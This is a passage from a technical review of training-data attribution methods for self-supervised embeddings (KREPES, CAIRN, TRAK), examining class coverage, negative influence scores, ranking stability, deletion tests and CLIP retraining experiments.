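Imbalanced classes make high agreement easy to achieve. About 76% of the people in the original Adult data earn $50,000 a year or less, so a method that returned the same low earner for every query would agree with about 76% of the labels without explaining any particular query. In CoverType, the largest of the seven classes makes up about 49% of the data, so always returning the same example from that class would give about 49% agreement. An influence score can behave almost this way when a few landmarks have very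 large displacements and rank highly for almost every query. Reporting agreement separately for each class would reveal the problem, since the method that always returns a low earner would score 100% on low earners and 0% on high earners.

Zarvandi and colleagues also show pictures from CIFAR-10 and report that the top landmarks for a cat share its pose, colour or background as well as its class. They conclude that the model captures subtle differences within a class. That conclusion is reasonable for the kernel, but the pictures are little evidence about the objective, because a landmark's displacement is the same for every query. Any difference between two cats' top landmarks must therefore come from the similarities, which Zarvandi and colleagues computed before fitting the loss.

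### Do negative scores show repulsion?

Some landmarks have negative influence scores. Zarvandi and colleagues take these as evidence that the objective pushes the landmark and the query apart, as a contrastive loss does with negative pairs. If this were right, the scores could be used to distinguish the two families of objectives.

But the sign of the score does not depend on the fitted loss. The score is the kernel similarity times the length of the displacement, which can't be negative. Suppose the similarity between a landmark and a query is $-0.2$. The score is $-0.10$ if SimCLR moves the landmark's coefficient by 0.5, and $-0.06$ if Barlow Twins moves it by 0.3. A random displacement would also give a negative score. With a given kernel, adding or removing negative pairs can't turn a positive score negative or a negative one positive.

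A negative score does not even mean that the landmark's term pushes the query away. Let the landmark's embedding be $(1,0)$, its similarity to the query $-0.4$ and its displacement $(-0.5,0)$. Its contribution to the query's movement is

$$-0.4\times(-0.5,\,0)=(0.2,\,0),$$

which points towards the landmark, although the score is $-0.2$. If the similarity were $0.4$, the score would be positive and the contribution would point away. The concept-conditioned score keeps the direction of the displacement, so it avoids this problem along its chosen direction.

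The sign can also depend on the random output layer that KREPES uses to compute the kernel. Suppose that the features entering the output layer are orthogonal for two inputs, so that only the gradients of the lower layers contribute. If those gradients give the matrix

$$B(x)B(x')^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

random output weights of $(1,0.5)$ produce a similarity of $0.75$, and weights of $(0.5,1)$ produce $-0.75$. The same pair of images would then appear to attract or repel each other depending on the draw. Centring the kernel, a common step before kernel PCA, also creates negative values. It makes the similarities of each input to the whole dataset add up to zero, so some must be negative unless they are all zero.

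Objectives without negative pairs also spread embeddings out. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (Zenke Lab, 2026) derives contrastive losses, VICReg and stop-gradient methods from one framework. Every objective in it combines a term that aligns views with a term that spreads the embeddings to prevent collapse. VICReg's variance penalty, for example, can be reduced only by moving some images apart. So even if the influence score did measure repulsion, finding repulsion would not show that it came from negative pairs.

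There is a simple reason why centred embeddings in particular tend to point away from each other. If $N$ embeddings average zero, their inner products satisfy

$$\sum_{i\neq j}z_i^\top z_j=-\sum_i\|z_i\|^2 .$$

The average inner product between different images is therefore negative unless every embedding is zero. With only two images, the embeddings must be exact opposites. Barlow Twins centres its embeddings, so it produces negative inner products without explicitly comparing two different images.

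Objectives can still affect the sign indirectly, through the encoder that supplies the kernel. Zarvandi and colleagues list separate pretrained networks for different losses in the 2026 experiments. Pretraining with SimCLR might change an encoder's gradients so that two images have a negative similarity, while pretraining with VICReg leaves it positive. The difference between the encoders would be real, but it would come from pretraining rather than from the displacements that KREPES fits. It might also come from differences in architecture, training data or training time.

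The same ambiguity affects class coverage and any other comparison of rankings when each objective has its own encoder. The 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10 avoided this by using one kernel for the four main objectives. With that shared kernel, SimCLR covered the classes slightly sooner than BYOL, so class coverage didn't distinguish the families of objectives.

One could separate the two effects by fitting every loss to every encoder's kernel, for example both SimCLR and VICReg to the kernel of a SimCLR encoder, and then both to the kernel of a VICReg encoder. Differences between fits to the same kernel would come from the loss and its optimisation, and differences between kernels under the same loss would come from the encoders. To look for repulsion directly, one could measure whether the embeddings of two images move apart during the fit, after accounting for any overall change of scale.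 Repeating the SimCLR fit with weaker negative terms would then test whether the negatives cause this.

### Audits of census records, terrain and faces

Zarvandi and colleagues' most practical claim from KREPES is that self-supervised learning on Adult-1M, an enlarged version of the Adult data, shows bias by using demographic proxies for income. The records that are influential for a given person tend to come from people who share demographic characteristics with that person, and these characteristics correlate with income.

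The columns and the augmentation make such a result likely. The Adult data include sex, race, marital status and family relationship among the inputs, so even the nearest neighbours in the original table would often share them. In the 2025 experiments, Zarvandi and colleagues created views of a record by adding noise and randomly dropping features. If one view has lost the sex column and the other has lost the column containing "husband", the model must use the correlation between being a husband and being male to match them. The objective rewards an encoder for learning such correlations, with or without negative pairs.

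An audit that lists influential people can reveal this pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern affects decisions. In the original data, about 30% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, so landmarks that match a query on sex will also tend to match it on income. A stronger test would change only a person's recorded sex and measure how much the embedding and a later income prediction change. A comparison with nearest-neighbour search would also show whether the influence score provides any additional information.

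The abstract describes the audit as needing no supervision, which is true of the fit because neither the kernel model nor its loss requires income labels. But showing that a characteristic is a proxy for income takes some information about income.

The enlarged dataset also makes the results harder to assess. The original Adult data contain 48,842 records, so a million rows is more than 20 for each original record. Zarvandi and colleagues do not explain how they created the additional rows. If they copied or slightly altered existing records before splitting the data, almost every test record would have a near-copy in the training set. Landmarks that resemble a query would then be easy to find and would usually share its label. If they used a generative model, the audit could partly reflect correlations that this model introduced or exaggerated. The accuracy of about 84% is ordinary for Adult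 and gives no sign of leakage, but near-copies would help a linear classifier much less than they would help a ranking based on similarity.

The 2026 version lists CoverType as having one million rows but gives a test set of 116,202, which is a fifth of the original dataset's 581,012 rows. The 2025 version gives the size as 581,000. The experiments therefore probably used the original data, and the one-million figure may be an error.

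Zarvandi and colleagues also apply the audit to CoverType and FairFace. FairFace contains face photographs labeled by race, gender and age, chosen so that seven racial groups have roughly equal shares. A random landmark therefore has about a one in seven chance of matching the query's group. A much higher match rate would mean that the ranking groups faces by race or by something that correlates with it, such as lighting or the source of the photographs. As with Adult, comparing objectives would require the same encoder, or encoders trained under matched conditions.

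The concept scores can be similarly hard to interpret. In the 2025 "sea" example, airplane landmarks contributed positively when the query showed the sea, but also when it showed a very blue sky. This suggests that the concept direction partly represents the colour blue. Automobile landmarks contributed negatively, as expected, because the negative examples that defined the direction included automobiles but not airplanes.

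### Spectral entropy as a guide to tuning

Because labels are needed both for coverage and for choosing parameters by accuracy, Zarvandi and colleagues propose spectral entropy as a signal for tuning without labels. Spectral entropy measures how evenly a model uses its dimensions. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_h$ are the eigenvalues of a covariance or similar matrix and $p_j$ is the share of $\lambda_j$ in their total, the entropy is

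$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^h p_j\log p_j .$$

For two dimensions, it ranges from 0, when one dimension has all the variance, to $\log2\approx0.69$, when both have the same variance. The idea builds on the 2025 results, in which the optimisers that used curvature generally produced more accurate embeddings and flatter spectra of $A^\top A$, where $A$ is the matrix of coefficients.

Low entropy can be a sign that an embedding has collapsed into a few dimensions. High entropy is less informative, because random noise with equal variance in every dimension has the maximum entropy. Tuning only for entropy might therefore favor a model that amplifies noise.

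Comparing entropy across objectives is even riskier. In the exact kernel solutions, the simple contrastive loss and Barlow Twins can find the same directions but scale them differently. If two directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, the contrastive embedding keeps those proportions and has an entropy of about 0.06, computed from the products between views that enter the loss. Barlow Twins rescales both directions to 1 and reaches 0.69. An unregularised linear classifier would perform equally well on either embedding. Entropy is therefore more useful for choosing parameters within one objective than for deciding which objective learned more, and even that use requires checking against labels at least once that higher entropy goes with better embeddings.

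## How stable the landmark rankings are

KREPES explains an embedding with a short ranked list of landmarks. The list is useful only if running the method again would give a similar one. Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* that rankings estimated from noisy data can be very sensitive to small changes. For example, if the tenth and eleventh landmarks score 0.301 and 0.300, an error of 0.002 can swap them.

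Mukherjee and colleagues, at Purdue University, study these errors with CAIRN, a variant of KREPES that they released as a preprint in September 2026. CAIRN keeps the KREPES score (the similarity between landmark and query times the length of the landmark's displacement) and tries to certify the resulting list. Four approximations affect the score:

- **Random heads.** A head is a random combination of the network's outputs that reduces the matrix-valued eNTK to one number per pair of inputs. KREPES uses one head, and CAIRN can average over several.
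- **Gradient sketch.** A network with 5 million parameters has gradients with 5 million entries. CAIRN compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers.
- **Landmark sample.** Only the chosen training examples have terms in the sum.
- **Coefficient fit.** KREPES takes one Gauss–Newton step. CAIRN trains the coefficients for up to 20 epochs with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, so its result depends on the order of the training batches and on when training stops.

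For a given landmark and query, the heads and the sketch affect only the similarity, while the landmark sample and the fit affect only the displacement.

### Error from heads and sketch

For a network with $d$ outputs and $P$ parameters, CAIRN estimates the similarity as

$$\hat k(x,x')=\frac1h\sum_{j=1}^h\big\langle S\,J(x)^\top w_j,\;S\,J(x')^\top w_j\big\rangle .$$

The $h$ heads $w_j$ have independent normal entries with variance $1/d$. The sketch $S$ randomly flips the signs of the gradient's entries, mixes them all together, keeps $s$ of the $P$ results at random and rescales them. On average the estimate equals $k^\star=\mathrm{tr}\,K(x,x')/d$, the mean of the eNTK's diagonal entries. Mukherjee and colleagues derive its exact variance,

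$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat k)=\frac{2\|\bar K\|_F^2}{h\,d^2}+\frac{P-s}{(P-1)\,s}\Big[\Big(1-\frac1h\Big)\Phi_{\mathrm{avg}}+\frac1h\,\Phi_{\mathrm{one}}\Big],$$

where $\bar K$ is the symmetric part of $K(x,x')$. The quantity $\Phi$ is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of a symmetrised $P\times P$ matrix of gradient products. For $\Phi_{\mathrm{one}}$ that matrix comes from a single head, and one averages $\Phi$ over draws of the head. For $\Phi_{\mathrm{avg}}$ one averages the matrix over heads before computing $\Phi$.

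The variance due to the heads falls as $1/h$. The variance due to the sketch is zero when $s=P$, since the sketch then discards nothing. Otherwise, some of it remains no matter how many heads one uses, because all the heads share one sketch.

For the three-parameter network from the first section, the eNTK between the inputs 1 and 3 has diagonal entries 15 and 6 and off-diagonal entries of $-6$, so the similarity $k^\star$ is 10.5. The squares of the entries add up to 333, so the variance with $h$ heads and no sketch is $166.5/h$. The standard deviation is therefore 12.9 with one head, which is larger than the similarity, and 1.29 with 100 heads.

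The relative error from using one head can be much smaller in larger networks. If $K(x,x')$ is a multiple of the identity, it is about $\sqrt{2/d}$, or 6% for 512 outputs. The sketch's error, by contrast, doesn't shrink with the similarity. For one head and two gradients of length 1, a sketch of width $s=4096$, which CAIRN uses to select landmarks, adds an error with a standard deviation of at most about 0.02. This is small compared with a similarity of 0.5, but it can be larger than a similarity of 0.01.

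Mukherjee and colleagues report that the formula matches measured variances within 4%. In an appendix, they also test it on the kernel of a real network with 8 outputs and 1,864 parameters. Without a sketch, the measured variance was within 7% of the prediction. With a sketch, they had not saved the quantities needed to evaluate the exact formula, so they used a cruder approximation that ignores the effect of $h$ on the sketch error. The measured variance was 0.24 to 1.27 times the value this approximation gave. The appendix results therefore confirm the formula's part for the heads more directly than its part for the sketch.

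### When CAIRN certifies a list

Suppose that the landmarks and their coefficients are fixed. Let $\omega_l$ be the length of landmark $l$'s displacement and $V_l$ the variance of its estimated similarity to the query, computed with fresh heads and a fresh sketch. The estimated score is $\hat I_l=\hat k(x_l,x)\,\omega_l$. By Chebyshev's inequality, it lies within

$$\varepsilon_l=\omega_l\sqrt{V_l/\delta_l}$$

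of the score under the exact kernel, except with probability at most $\delta_l$. CAIRN certifies the set $T$ of top-ranked landmarks if the intervals separate:

$$\min_{l\in T}\big(\hat I_l-\varepsilon_l\big)>\max_{j\notin T}\big(\hat I_j+\varepsilon_j\big).$$

The probability of issuing a wrong certificate is then at most the sum of the $\delta_l$.

Suppose four landmarks have estimated scores of 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, and each has an allowed failure probability of 0.01, so that every interval extends ten standard deviations to either side. If the standard deviation of each score is 0.005, the lowest value for the top two is $0.40-0.05=0.35$ and the highest for the others is $0.20+0.05=0.25$, so CAIRN certifies the top two. If the standard deviation is 0.012, the lowest value for the top two is 0.28 and the highest for the others is 0.32, so CAIRN does not certify them. But the gap between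 the second and third scores is almost 17 standard deviations, and the order is very probably right.

The intervals become more conservative as the number of landmarks grows. On Adult, Mukherjee and colleagues use 2,000 terms, 1,000 for each of the two views. Dividing a total failure probability of 5% equally among them leaves 0.000025 each, which makes the intervals extend 200 standard deviations in each direction. If the errors followed a normal distribution, 4.2 would be enough. Narrowing the intervals to that width by averaging would require more than 2,000 times as many heads and a correspondingly finer sketch.

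An upper bound that requires only the similarity of each input to itself can also replace the variance $V_l$. If these self-similarities are 1 and there are 16 heads, the bound on the standard deviation is about 0.35, regardless of how many outputs the network has. The certificate is therefore safe but hard to obtain. It also guarantees only that the exact kernel would give the same top set with the same landmarks and coefficients, not that the listed examples shaped the encoder.

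### The floor from repeated fits

If one fits the coefficients again, the displacements change too. Let $\kappa$ be the exact similarity and $V$ the variance of its estimate, and let the displacement's length have mean $\bar\omega$ and variance $\tau^2$ over repeated fits. If the similarity and the displacement are independent, the variance of their product is

$$\sigma^2=V\bar\omega^2+\kappa^2\tau^2+V\tau^2 .$$

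More accurate similarities reduce $V$, which shrinks the first and third terms but does not change the middle one. With $\kappa=0.5$, $V=0.01$, $\bar\omega=0.4$ and $\tau=0.02$, the three terms are 0.0016, 0.0001 and 0.000004, so most of the variance comes from kernel error. Even with an exact kernel, the standard deviation is 0.01, and at a failure probability of 0.01 the interval extends 0.1 on either side of a score of 0.2. Mukherjee and colleagues call this remaining width the coefficient-fit floor. If intervals of this width overlap, no number of heads and no sketch can produce a certificate.

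In the paper's synthetic example, the floor is 28 times the gap between the fifth and sixth scores, so a better kernel alone would never be enough to certify the top five. This figure is an estimate from a finite number of runs.

They also tested the variance formula on 12 landmarks and one query. Over 64 repetitions, the measured variance was between 0.88 and 1.14 times the prediction. The kernel term made up 83–89% of the predicted variance and the fit term 8–14%. Without any kernel error, the intervals would still be about 28–37% as wide, because their width is proportional to the square root of the variance.

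A high floor limits what the certificate can establish, but the ranking may still be stable. The certificate treats each landmark separately and allows for the worst combination of errors, whereas in real fits the scores of many landmarks may rise or fall together. Suppose that two landmarks have average scores of 0.50 and 0.45, and that each new fit multiplies both by the same positive factor, with a standard deviation of 10%. The first landmark then ranks higher every time, but at a failure probability of 0.01 their intervals run from 0 to 1.00 and from 0 to 0.90, so they overlap almost completely.

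CAIRN's lists changed very little when Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. They measured the overlap between two top-10 sets as the number of shared landmarks divided by the number that appear in either set, so two sets that share nine landmarks score $9/11\approx0.82$. The median overlap was 1.00 in four of the six combinations of dataset and loss, and 0.97 in the other two.

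This is good evidence that batch order hardly affects the list, but batch order is only one source of instability. The runs reused the same stored kernels and landmarks, so the heads, sketch and landmark sample did not vary. The sets also contain the landmarks with the largest displacements overall, not those with the highest scores for a particular query.

Changing the landmark sample could have a far greater effect. Two uniform samples of 1,000 from Adult's 48,842 records would share about 20 records, so even if the records' relative order stayed the same, the two top-10 lists would usually have nothing in common. Neither certificate covers this, because each tracks only the scores of landmarks already in the sum.

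### Class coverage depends on the landmark selector

Mukherjee and colleagues compared six ways of choosing landmarks. The first two were uniform sampling and k-means++, the method KREPES uses. The third, determinantal sampling, favours sets of dissimilar examples, and the fourth, farthest-point search, repeatedly adds the example farthest from the current set. The last two both use pivoted Cholesky, which repeatedly adds the example whose features the current landmarks reproduce worst. One applies it to the sketched eNTK and the other to a simpler substitute kernel. The table gives the number of top-ranked landmarks needed to cover all ten MNIST digits or both Adult income classes.

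| Selector | MNIST, Barlow Twins | MNIST, SimCLR | MNIST, VICReg | Adult, Barlow Twins | Adult, SimCLR | Adult, VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 130 | 131 | 55 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| K-means++ | 67 | 50 | 78 | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Determinantal sampling | 96 | 31 | 68 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Farthest-point search | 93 | 46 | 42 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Pivoted Cholesky, eNTK | 55 | 59 | 53 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
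| Pivoted Cholesky, substitute kernel | 67 | 37 | 65 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

On MNIST, SimCLR has the best coverage with three of the six selectors, and VICReg has the best with the other three. Barlow Twins never comes first, although it did in KREPES's results on CIFAR-10. The selectors rank the three losses in four different orders. SimCLR, the only contrastive loss of the three, can come first or last depending on the selector, even with the same data and kernel, so coverage here doesn't separate contrastive from non-contrastive objectives.

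The starting coefficients also affect the ranking. In another experiment, which used k-means++ landmarks and random starting coefficients, VICReg moved from last to first on MNIST. The numbers were 41 for VICReg, 73 for SimCLR and 91 for Barlow Twins.

All 18 MNIST numbers in the table exceed 29, the approximate average for a random order of balanced classes. A shortage of one digit among the landmarks could explain this for some selectors. It is unlikely to explain it for uniform sampling, which should give nearly balanced classes but has the two highest numbers in the table. With uniform sampling, the largest displacements seem to concentrate on some digits, which is the opposite of the class diversity that Zarvandi and colleagues found with Barlow Twins.

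How well the landmarks approximate the kernel barely predicts their coverage, so it is a poor criterion for choosing them. On MNIST, the landmarks failed to reproduce 0.53% of the kernel's trace with uniform sampling and 0.51% with determinantal sampling, but SimCLR needed 131 landmarks with uniform sampling and 31 with determinantal sampling. A small approximation error doesn't indicate which landmarks will move most. The error also falls gradually, by about 40% each time the number of landmarks doubles, so it doesn't suggest a natural number to use.

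Mukherjee and colleagues recommend pivoted Cholesky on the substitute kernel because its coverage was never more than 1.55 times the best in any column. K-means++ reached 8.5 times the best for Barlow Twins on Adult, where it needed 17 landmarks instead of 2. But Adult has only two classes, so a single record determines this number. The substitute kernel for Adult also has a rank of only 96, so pivoted Cholesky chose only 96 of the 1,000 landmarks and a separate rule chose the other 904. The Adult results are therefore weak evidence for pivoted Cholesky.

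### Principal components or a random start

Zarvandi and colleagues found that starting at the principal components gave higher accuracy than a random start in all nine settings they tried, by 0.24 to 4.16 percentage points. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the random start gave higher accuracy in five of six settings. They also tested starts that use the augmentations. These are built from the leading eigenvectors of $K_A^\top K_B+K_B^\top K_A$, where $K_A$ and $K_B$ hold the centred similarities of the two views of the training data to the landmarks. Contrastive spectral initialisation uses the eigenvectors directly, and alignment–uniformity initialisation uses them after a rescaling by the variation within each view.

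| Dataset and loss | Random | Principal components | Alignment–uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Barlow Twins | 90.64% | 87.15% | 90.98% |
| MNIST, SimCLR | 93.30% | 96.15% | 97.33% |
| MNIST, VICReg | 93.23% | 90.30% | 93.06% |
| Adult, Barlow Twins | 81.59% | 81.01% | 81.66% |
| Adult, SimCLR | 81.98% | 81.29% | 81.86% |
| Adult, VICReg | 81.43% | 80.72% | 80.38% |

Contrastive spectral initialisation beat the principal components in all six settings, and alignment–uniformity in five.

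The conflict with KREPES is narrower than it appears from these counts. Only Barlow Twins and SimCLR on Adult appear in both comparisons, where the differences are 0.5 to 0.7 points in either direction. KREPES used an enlarged version of Adult and ordinary accuracy, while Mukherjee and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which gives both income classes equal weight. The fitting procedures differ even more. A good start has a large effect on the final model when fitting takes a single step, but Adam can make up for a poor start over many epochs, so both results may be right for their own procedure.

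The score measures how far a coefficient moves from its start, so the most accurate start may not be the best one for explanations. If a coefficient ends at $(1,0.5)$, its displacement has length 0.5 from a start at $(1,0)$ and 1.12 from a start at $(0,1)$. Contrastive spectral initialisation uses a matrix closely related to the one that solves the simplified Barlow Twins loss, so its start already includes some of what the objective would teach the model, and the displacement leaves that part out. Starting at the principal components at least keeps the influence of the augmentations in the displacement.

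### CAIRN against a reimplemented KREPES solver

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the fitting procedures themselves by reimplementing the KREPES solver and running it from the same principal-component start as CAIRN, with the same kernels and losses. They measured accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Dataset and loss | CAIRN | KREPES | Speed-up with CAIRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Barlow Twins | 84.10% | 84.01% | 10.5× |
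| Adult, SimCLR | 84.08% | 84.35% | 3.8× |
| Adult, VICReg | 84.02% | 84.33% | 11.3× |
| MNIST, Barlow Twins | 96.30% | 96.31% | 5.7× |
| MNIST, SimCLR | 96.10% | 94.49% | 3.3× |
| MNIST, VICReg | 96.13% | 92.99% | 2.5× |

In the last two settings, the embedding was less accurate after the KREPES step than at the start. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to the solver's poor convergence. The solver computed products with the curvature matrix correctly to about ten decimal places, but for Barlow Twins on Adult its remaining error levelled off at about 20% of the original. Accuracy in that setting moved between 83.72% and 84.13% as the solver ran, so changing only the stopping point could reverse the small difference from CAIRN.

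Mukherjee and colleagues overstate the solver's role when they attribute the accuracy gains to it alone, because they kept the CAIRN checkpoint with the highest accuracy on labelled validation data but used KREPES's final iterate whatever its accuracy. Where the step made the embedding worse, the same rule would probably have chosen an iterate close to the start for KREPES. Choosing CAIRN's checkpoint this way also means that labels influence which ranking a user sees, as they do with the 2025 KREPES models.

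### A stricter deletion test

Zarvandi and colleagues reported that deleting ten top landmarks lowered a classifier's confidence far more than random deletion did. Mukherjee and colleagues used a stricter test. They removed from the sum the terms for the ten landmarks with the largest displacements, recomputed the embeddings, and measured confidence as the share of a test point's 50 nearest neighbours that belonged to the most common class. The ranking passed only if removing the top ten lowered confidence more than removing any of 20 random sets of ten landmarks did.

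The landmark ranking passed in two of six settings, SimCLR and VICReg on Adult, where the damage was 1.45 to 1.58 times that of the most harmful random set. A random ranking would pass any one setting with probability $1/21$ and, if the settings were independent, at least two of six with probability 0.03. Both passes come from the same dataset and kernel, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be from independent settings.

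A separate test in the appendix gives the percentage of 30 random sets that did less damage than the top ten landmarks. The test ranks landmarks in three ways: by displacement, by the size of their contribution to the embedding, and by how much the embedding changes without them.

| Dataset and loss | Stricter test | CAIRN, displacement | KREPES, displacement | CAIRN, best of three | KREPES, best of three |
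|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Barlow Twins | fail | 7 | 23 | 83 | 73 |
| Adult, SimCLR | pass | 97 | 70 | 97 | 93 |
| Adult, VICReg | pass | 0 | 57 | 83 | 57 |
| MNIST, Barlow Twins | fail | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, SimCLR | fail | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, VICReg | fail | 90 | 73 | 100 | 73 |

Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the best of the three percentiles, which is never lower for CAIRN than for KREPES. Taking the best of three makes both methods look better, since three independent random rankings would have an average best percentile of about 75. KREPES does better than CAIRN on displacement, the quantity that the influence score uses, in two of the three Adult settings.

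The two deletion tests also give conflicting results. For VICReg on Adult, the displacement ranking passes the stricter test but does less damage than all 30 random sets in the appendix. For Barlow Twins and SimCLR on MNIST, it fails the stricter test but does more damage than all 30. Ten more random sets can't explain these reversals. The most likely cause is a difference between the fitted models, such as their starting coefficients or landmarks, which would mean that a ranking's success in a deletion test is unstable.

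The Adam optimizer may be part of the problem, as Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge. It divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of that coordinate's gradient. At their learning rate, the first step moves almost every coordinate by about 0.0125, so with 256 coordinates nearly every landmark moves a distance of about 0.2, whatever the size of its gradient. Later steps do create differences between landmarks, but these only indirectly reflect how strongly the objective pulls on each one.

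Besides its baseline, the KREPES test differs in what it measures. Zarvandi and colleagues ran it on the frozen network's embeddings, so it measured which landmarks affect a nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions in that embedding space, not which terms matter in the surrogate's sum. If the classifier's reference points were 1,000 landmarks, deleting ten at random would remove an average of 0.5 of a query's 50 neighbours, and confidence would hardly change. Landmarks similar to the query would include many of those neighbours, so random deletion is an especially weak baseline here.

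Zarvandi and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to these results. Running both deletion tests on the same fitted models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests and how much from the fits.

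## Checking attributions by removing data and retraining

A KREPES explanation can use a photograph as a landmark even if the encoder wasn't trained on it. If the photograph resembles the query, its term contributes to the surrogate's embedding, and deleting the term changes that embedding. But the photograph can't have affected the encoder's weights. The deletion tests of KREPES and CAIRN can't detect this lack of influence, because both leave those weights unchanged.

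To test whether an example caused an embedding, one must remove it before pretraining, train a new encoder on the remaining data and compare the two encoders. The result can differ a lot from deleting the example's term from the surrogate after training. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph and only one is a landmark, deleting that landmark's term may change the surrogate considerably, but retraining without that copy will hardly change the encoder because the other copy still supplies nearly the same gradients.

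Two training runs on identical data produce different encoders if their random seeds differ, and under some losses the embeddings may also differ by an arbitrary rotation. Comparing encoders therefore requires averaging over several runs and using a measure that rotation doesn't affect, such as the cosine similarity between two embeddings. Retraining once for every training image takes far too much compute, so researchers usually predict the effect of removing images with an already trained model and check the predictions with a limited number of retraining runs.

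### How TRAK predicts the effect of removal

An influential method of this kind is TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023). It starts from a classifier that gives the correct class of example $z$ a probability $p(z;\theta)$. The quantity to explain, called the output function, is the log-odds

$$f(z;\theta)=\log\frac{p(z;\theta)}{1-p(z;\theta)} .$$

The usual loss, $-\log p$, then equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the loss of logistic regression. Unlike $f$, the output of logistic regression is linear in its parameters. TRAK therefore replaces $f$ with its first-order expansion around the trained parameters, which turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f$.

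For logistic regression, a standard formula approximates the effect of leaving out one example by a single Newton step. The formula needs an inverse matrix with as many rows as the network has parameters, so TRAK first multiplies every gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to $k$ numbers, $\phi(z)$. Park and colleagues also drop two factors that made little difference in practice. The score of training example $z_i$ for the query $z$ is then

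$$\tau_i(z)=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i),$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of the training examples and $p_i$ is the probability of the correct class for $z_i$. A positive score predicts that removing the example would lower the output.

This is again a coefficient, $1-p_i$, times a kernel. The kernel differs from the eNTK because of the inverse, which reduces an example's weight when many other examples have similar gradients. Suppose 100 training examples have the projected gradient $(1,0)$, one has $(0,1)$, and the query has $(1,1)$. An ordinary inner product gives all 101 examples a similarity of 1. The inverse reduces this to 0.01 for each of the 100 and leaves it at 1 for the remaining example.

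The full method averages the kernels and the coefficients over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. It then shrinks the scores towards zero, which removes the smallest ones.

### The linear datamodelling score

To evaluate such scores, Park and colleagues propose the linear datamodelling score. One draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, trains a model on each and records its output for the query. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodelling score is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs:

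$$\mathrm{LDS}(z)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(z;\theta^\star(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(z)\big\}_{j=1}^m\Big),$$

where $\theta^\star(S_j)$ are the parameters after training on $S_j$. Suppose three training examples have scores of 3, 1 and $-2$. The predictions for the three possible pairs are 4, 1 and $-1$. If the retrained models give 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, the order is right and the score is 1, even though the sizes are wrong.

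In their main experiments, Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each with half of the training data, and trained five models on each to average out the effect of the random seed. They used the same 500 models for all 2,000 queries and averaged the score over the queries. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored 0.355 with 100 independently trained models and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from five training runs. With a smaller projection, it scored 0.100 when the gradients came from models trained for one epoch and 0.308 when they came from models trained for 25. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the kernel is more informative after training than at the start.

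A good linear datamodelling score doesn't guarantee a good ranked list, because a sum over half the training set can be roughly right even when many of its terms are wrong. Datamodels, an earlier method by Ilyas and colleagues, fit their scores directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained models. TRAK predicted outputs about as well with less than a hundredth of the computation. But on CIFAR-10, the two methods' scores for individual training examples had a correlation of only 0.26, even among examples with nonzero datamodel weights. Noise in both sets of scores may explain part of this.

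### Removing training pairs from CLIP

The most relevant experiment for embeddings concerns CLIP, a contrastive model that places images and captions in a common space. For a batch of $n$ image-caption pairs, let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss for pair $i$ is $-\log p_1-\log p_2$, with

$$p_1=\frac{\exp(S_{ii})}{\sum_j\exp(S_{ij})},\qquad p_2=\frac{\exp(S_{ii})}{\sum_j\exp(S_{ji})} .$$

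The first term rewards the model for matching the image to its caption, and the second for matching the caption to its image. The loss closely resembles SimCLR's, with the caption in place of the second view.

Park and colleagues use the sum of the two log-odds as the output function:

$$f=-\log\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(S_{ij}-S_{ii})-\log\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(S_{ji}-S_{ii}) .$$

(Their printed version also includes $j=i$ in the sums, which would give log-probabilities rather than log-odds.) They say this choice reduces the problem to logistic regression, which is true of each matching task separately but not of the sum. If both log-odds are 0, the loss is 1.39, but if they are 2 and $-2$, the loss is 2.25 even though their sum is still 0. The derivation is therefore less rigorous than for classifiers, and the evidence for the method comes from retraining.

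They trained CLIP models on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each of 100 image-caption pairs from the validation set, they removed the training pairs with the highest scores, retrained from scratch ten times and measured how far the cosine similarity between the target image and its caption fell. Removing the top 400, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's own embedding space lowered it by only 0.11. Removing the pairs that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect.

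This is strong evidence that the TRAK scores identify groups of examples that shaped these embeddings, but the test can't show that each of the 400 pairs mattered. It also takes a lot of compute, since comparing three methods on 100 targets, with ten runs for each combination, requires 3,000 training runs.

The pairs that TRAK selected often looked less relevant than the nearest neighbours. For a picture of giraffes whose caption didn't mention giraffes, the neighbours all showed giraffes, while several of TRAK's top pairs showed other animals but had captions with the phrase "a couple of animals". In another case, the nearest neighbour was a picture of a polar bear that had a negative TRAK score. A list like TRAK's for the giraffe picture would do badly in a test that counts how many top examples share the query's class, although TRAK did better in the retraining tests.

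Park and colleagues found a similar gap in a language model they had fine-tuned on short texts. Accuracy on the tested facts fell by 12% when they removed the texts that stated those facts and fine-tuned again, and by 34% when they instead removed the texts that TRAK ranked highest.

### What the approximations lose

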